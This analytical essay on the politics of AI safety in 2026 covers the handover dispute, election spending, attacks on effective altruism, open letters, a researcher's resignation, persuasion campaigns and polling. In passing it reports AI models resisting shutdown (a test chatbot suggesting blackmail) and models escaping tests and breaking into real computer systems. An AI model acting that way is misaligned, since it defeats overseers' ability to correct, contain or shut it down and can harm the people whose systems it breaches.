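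Better evidence would come from a bill that Anthropic opposed and other safety advocates supported. If wealthy current and former Anthropic employees funded efforts to pass it, Williams would be wrong. The leaked federal draft could become such a case if Congress takes it up and the safety groups want to protect state laws.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The other half of Williams's charge, that the movement is willing to hand the future to AI, became a public quarrel within a week. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Likewise, if AI becomes better than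 any person at preventing disasters, more people might die if we refuse to let it do so.

Mills also collected several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists, and suggested that in one possible future economy, AI would distribute resources according to values derived from people's own. An old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

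Rivals objected publicly, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball of OpenAI said there was a "silent consensus" that one would happen. He told Mills that this expectation was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them thought a handover would be good.

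Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wanted AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed competitors of using phrases like "human control and agency" as marketing while building the same products he was. Axios stood by its report.

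Amodei's distinction accounts for most of the quotations. An emergency system that brakes without the driver's approval doesn't govern anybody. His remark about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he offered it as only one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

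The distinction could also break down gradually. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes in the same article, fears that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then hand over one task after another, each time for sensible reasons, until they could no longer supervise the whole, even though nobody had voted for AI to rule. Amodei sees a similar danger in AI research and wants people to keep supervising how AI builds its successors. In September Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code. The evaluation group Apollo Research wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated, which would give officials a number to follow.

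Commentators who share many of the same fears disagreed about Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything he knew of Amodei's public record and called Axios's framing uncharitable at best. He thinks none of the companies has a plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence, and that not building it is the only alternative to handover that isn't at least as bad. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Jan Leike, one of the company's best-known alignment researchers, has disowned the idea.

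Nobody knows how many people in the AI safety community want a handover. Williams cites an estimate of 30% to 40% by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, but this was her impression after three weeks of living in San Francisco, not a survey. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) opens with an employee of a leading AI company who expects AI to rule people for ever. He told her this was not his preferred outcome, only better than everyone dying. Whether he belongs in the estimate may depend on whether it counts everyone who expects a handover or only those who want one. The difference may not matter much for Williams's purposes, because someone who thinks a handover is inevitable has little reason to fight it and will work on making the future ruler kind. Vinge's 1993 paper left its readers in a similar position.

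### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry's main election group was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the PAC's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The PAC had separate affiliates to support Democrats and Republicans.

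On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) therefore treated the races partly as a fight within the industry. Other committees had a more populist message. One of them, Tomorrow Together, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against the Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

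By October the industry's committee was in trouble. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found the AI super PACs changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, gives the totals up to 6 November:

$27.9 million (industry) + $44.4 million (AI safety and populist committees) = $72.3 million.

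These totals cover only what committees spent independently for or against candidates, so they leave out some costs. They come from a tracker run by Transformer, which has the same main funder as much of the AI safety community, but the tracker relies on public filings that anyone can check.

Most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's fight against regulation. Two populist committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost.

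Eleven out of eleven sounds like proof that the money worked. But committees choose races they think they can win, and the Democrats had their best midterm result in decades. If each of the 11 had an 80% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, the chance of a clean sweep without any help from the advertisements would be

0.8<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.09.

With a 90% chance of winning each race, the chance of a clean sweep would be 31%. A sweep is even more likely in a landslide, because the races aren't independent when the same national mood affects all of them. The industry's losses are just as hard to interpret, since a committee that backed Republicans that year would probably have lost many races whatever it stood for.

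Analysts differ on how much AI mattered to voters. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Both claims can be true, because a lifelong Democrat who cares a great deal about AI might have voted the same way anyway. The pollsters also asked about AI and data centres together, so some of the 56% may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills.

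The ballot measures are much better evidence, because people voted on the issue itself. Of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, 40 went against the industry. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the computing capacity that companies planned to add in the United States. If even half that much is affected, voters worried about their household bills and their towns may slow AI more than all the AI safety community's research, fellowships and legislation have so far. But companies might build elsewhere, and the measures would not make the models they train any safer.

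### The campaign against effective altruism

Before the elections, the Trump administration had tried to discredit the people calling for regulation. After the Pentagon's post in September, an account linked to the department said that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the posts as part of a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

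Effective altruism is easier for officials to attack than the claim that companies may lose control of their AI systems. To rebut that claim, officials would have to discuss tests, accidents and forecasts, and disagree with the heads of the companies they wanted to help. The movement has a strange name, a convicted fraudster among its best-known donors, and members who are mostly young, left-leaning and highly educated. Forlini sees the campaign against it as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to legislation. The Pentagon also had its own grievance, because Anthropic had refused its terms earlier in the year.

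The officials also make a serious argument that AI safety groups are pushing for rules that would let China overtake the United States, and that voters should know who pays for the push. The second point is fair, because a small number of donors have funded fellows, research institutes and campaigns, and forum users have advised one another to play down the connection. Anyone who wants more disclosure from oil companies' think tanks has no reason to object to it here.

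But disclosing who funds an argument doesn't answer it. The label also fits badly, because the warnings that provoked the campaign came from company leaders such as Altman, whom directors with ties to effective altruism had once fired. Critics also worried that the attacks would make AI rules a partisan issue just as the parties were finding common ground. Forlini adds that public concern grew after the campaign began, and wonders whether the administration was giving the movement its biggest platform yet. The timing doesn't show that the campaign caused this growth, since the company leaders' warnings were in the news in the same weeks.

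Williams also wants the movement to lose influence, but for the opposite reason, that it won't restrain the companies enough. The administration has begun to study the danger that Trump called a hoax. In October its new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and people's control of the models. Hashim and Irwin report that it assigned Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

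## How the groups reach the public

For years the AI safety community hardly tried to persuade the public. Its donors instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars to convince universities, companies and officials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Some members also feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls this fear reasonable in hindsight, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

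A claim from a small community usually passes through several people before it reaches the public. Somebody famous repeats it, journalists report what they said, and a politician or video presenter picks it up. Most people then hear it from someone they already listen to. Studies of American voters in the 1940s found that respected people in a community swayed their neighbours more than newspapers and radio did directly.

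John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 *Time* article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that brings this warning to people who have never heard of LessWrong.

### Open letters

Open letters rely on the reputations of their signers. The Future of Life Institute wrote the first and third letters, and the Center for AI Safety wrote the second.

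| | Demand | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Bengio, Elon Musk, Yuval Noah Harari |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |

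The pause letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Musk signed it the same month he registered a new AI company.

The statement on extinction was a single sentence and contained no specific demands. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the call for a pause, could sign it without giving anything up. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, treat the speech as a sign that the idea is already shaping policy. The speech does show that a sentence from a San Francisco nonprofit could reach the head of the EU's executive in under four months. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021,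 so the statement can't explain why Europe decided to regulate AI.

The 2025 statement had the most varied signatories, including computer scientists, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former president of Ireland and a priest who advises the Vatican on AI. They could all sign because the statement did not specify who would enforce the ban or why it was needed. This allowed it to attract both Hinton, who fears losing control of the machines, and Bannon, who fears the people who own them. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, since this time the demand would have seriously harmed their businesses.

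Similar coalitions have formed since. Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader endorsed a declaration whose priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge". The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that these allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears, so their signatures are poor evidence of how many people expect extinction.

The 2023 letters seem to have impressed journalists and officials more than the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People can worry without searching, but the polls the paper cites didn't show growing fear either. The share of people concerned about losing control of AI held steady at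 about 60%.

### A book and a resignation

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025, for a general audience. It argues that companies adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. The book compares this with evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food. People came to like sweetness itself, and then invented sweeteners with no calories. The book argues that a superintelligence would similarly come to want something its makers never intended, and would pursue it by using up resources people need. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

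The comparison with evolution makes it plausible that training will miss its target, but not that every miss would be fatal. Unlike evolution, developers can also inspect and retrain a system, at least while it is too weak to resist.

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that such a stark message can work on most people. They cite research in which reminders of death made people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. They also think the danger is too far from everyday experience to feel real. Less than a year after their paper appeared, an equally stark message became one of the most widely seen warnings about AI so far.

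Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his charge that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), he also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. His post had more than 150 million views by 10 September.

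Others had said much the same to far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million in two days.

One difference was that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in reply to Coxon's post, and another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The writer Cal Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Politicians also responded within about two days, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". The public was already uneasy. Most Americans had turned against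 data centres by the spring, and over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems.

Lichtenberg adds a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Something as trivial as the timing of a recommendation algorithm can start a cascade, and a true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one. Coxon's enormous audience therefore doesn't make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

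The shares Coxon gave up are better evidence, at least of his sincerity. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of them would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing for his former employer.

Forlini (2026) objected that he had frightened people without telling them what to do. Duncan (2026), a software engineer, responded with *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile essay describing the rationalist community's rituals and scandals. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* had already argued that journalists should tell readers how much rationalists and effective altruists shape the discussion. Such details may help readers decide whom to trust, but they don't help them judge whether a company can control its models.

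### Paid persuasion

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has drawn far more views by paying YouTube creators than through its own channel, which received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first part of 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, a science programme run by the YouTube star Hank Green, received 1.8 million. Green leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so a campaign can pay to reach a presenter's audience without first persuading the presenter.

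Other groups train or fund creators. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, required experienced video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's impact on society. Their videos could cover job losses as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

A claim can become more extreme on its way to a large audience. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He had found the basis for the new title deep in Anthropic's paper, but someone who saw only the title would not have known that the experiment was a staged test.

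The AI industry has more money for publicity than the safety groups. Build American AI, a group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in November 2025. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute would need more than eight years to spend that much. OpenAI also bought a one-minute ad during the 2025 Super Bowl. Andreessen has nevertheless dismissed the safety groups' efforts as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money".

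The safety groups may also be paying to spread the wrong message. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists worried about AI, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. An average message therefore came up

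15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times

per person. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure how many people any of them would persuade, or whether those people would act. Participants in the foundation's discussion groups, for instance, cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the issue as political. The test also took place before the incidents and warnings of 2026, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

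### Protest and violence

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI. Its protests and those of similar groups have been small. In March 2026 a march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Soares spoke there, as did Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. One demand was that company heads promise to pause if everyone else did.

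Early on 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over the previous couple of years. (Police arrested two other people for shooting at the house within the next two days, but they reportedly had no connection with him.)

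PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Many social media users with no obvious tie to the AI safety community cheered the attack, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

Transformer argues that the attack may have been foreseeable, because the movement had not yet built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics when it warned them that they might all die. Someone who believes the warning and sees no lawful way to act on it may decide that violence is the lesser evil. This reasoning fails even on its own terms, since an attack on one executive doesn't stop other companies from building AI, but a frightened person may not think that far.

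The suspect doesn't fit Transformer's argument well, because he had already found a peaceful group and talked to its members. A larger movement might have held on to him, or it might have reached more people like him. One case isn't enough to tell which is more likely. Transformer points out that the history of climate activism is somewhat reassuring. Campaigners have called climate change an existential danger for decades without causing the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

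Campaigners still have to be careful what they say. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

Some people in the field don't want a mass movement. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a coalition built around jobs, children and data centres would drop existential risk once it had to choose. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that its contents will depend on which voters organise. The local votes on data centres in the midterms gave some support to both arguments, since the votes hurt the industry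 but did nothing about existential risk.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

Many AI ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how societies assess risks, quotes a similar complaint made by *Nature*'s editors in 2023. If they are right, reading about extinction should make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

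*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, also how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

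The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. All four groups thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none of the effects were real, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would still be expected to produce

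69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

false alarms. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold, and in the larger third study the difference was close to zero and pointed the other way.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't distract individual readers, but they provide little evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. AI ethics researchers who complain about grants and legislation may still be right. Hoes put the result modestly, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

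### What the news emphasises

News coverage of AI became more anxious after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of warning language as much as tripled. Journalists also mentioned "AI risks" more often without saying which ones, so a reader could take the phrase to mean a biased hiring program or the end of the world.

Gilardi and four co-authors described four narratives about generative AI in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. The first is that AI may escape human control and perhaps cause extinction. The second, from effective accelerationists, is that the benefits far outweigh small risks. The third is that present harms such as deepfakes should take priority over speculation, and the fourth is that rules are needed for both present and existential risks. A 2024 summary by the Hertie School, the university of co-author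 Anita Gohdes, reports that 46% of articles on generative AI were negative. The researchers warn that commercial or political interests may be behind any of these narratives, and that whichever one dominates can distort research and policy.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Harms to society ranked first among six categories, and existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls, so the sample may underrepresent newspapers that charge their readers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American outlets on the right gave most prominence to malicious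 use, and those on the left to social, economic and environmental risks.

People also fit what they read into ideas they already have. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They also held 57 interviews with 44 people who work in AI, some in 2021 and some in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. They looked for frames, the mental templates people use to interpret something new, and found three main debates: whether people design AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge from large-scale training, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

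This suggests one reason the same warning persuades some people but not others. "AI might resist being shut down" makes sense to someone who thinks of AI as a kind of mind, but sounds like a category mistake to someone who thinks of it as a tool. Field's survey of AI experts found a similar division. However, Anthis and colleagues did not test whether a new frame changes anyone's mind, and their newspaper data end in mid-2024. They found their interviewees through LinkedIn events, so the interviews reflect the views of professionals more than those of the public.

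### What the polls measure

A Politico poll from September 2026 found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Reports of the poll appeared eight days after Coxon resigned. Three months earlier, Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

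The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that fear more than doubled over the summer. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could truthfully say both that extinction is unlikely and that there is at least a moderate risk of it. They could also say they were concerned about a threat to human survival, as 73% did in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They would then be in the majority in all three polls without having changed their mind. Headlines exaggerate the answers further. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported the same Politico poll, but a person can see a moderate risk of something without being terrified of it.

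Questions that make people compare dangers give much lower numbers. When a 2023 poll asked Americans for the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without naming it. So of those who expected AI to wipe out humanity,

25 ÷ 27 ≈ 93%

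put two other issues first. The poll's headline says these voters "don't care", which is unfair to someone who worries about AI but can't pay the rent. Still, a politician who read only the 27% would overestimate how many votes the subject could move.

How a poll words the remedy also matters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" and that about eight in ten called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would say that control is unimportant, so the second answer reveals little about which laws respondents would accept. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.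 A person could give all of these answers and still sign the 2025 statement, which would prohibit superintelligence but not other AI.

Campaign groups also run polls. In one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause humanity significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". The condition makes this easy to agree with, even for people who expect companies to use proper safeguards.

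Even if concern really has risen, campaigners aren't the only reason. Most Americans have direct experience of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month, and 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about it. They have also read about chatbots and suicide, models breaking into real companies, and the heads of AI companies asking to slow down. Opposition to data centres became a majority view months before Coxon's post, and many opponents were worried about their electricity bills.

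Both sides have reasons to exaggerate what campaigns achieve. Safety groups need to show their donors results. Sacks blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and officials could more easily ignore that dislike if campaigners had manufactured it. Researchers could test the campaigns' effect more fairly by showing ControlAI's videos in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then asking residents of all the towns the same questions a few months later.
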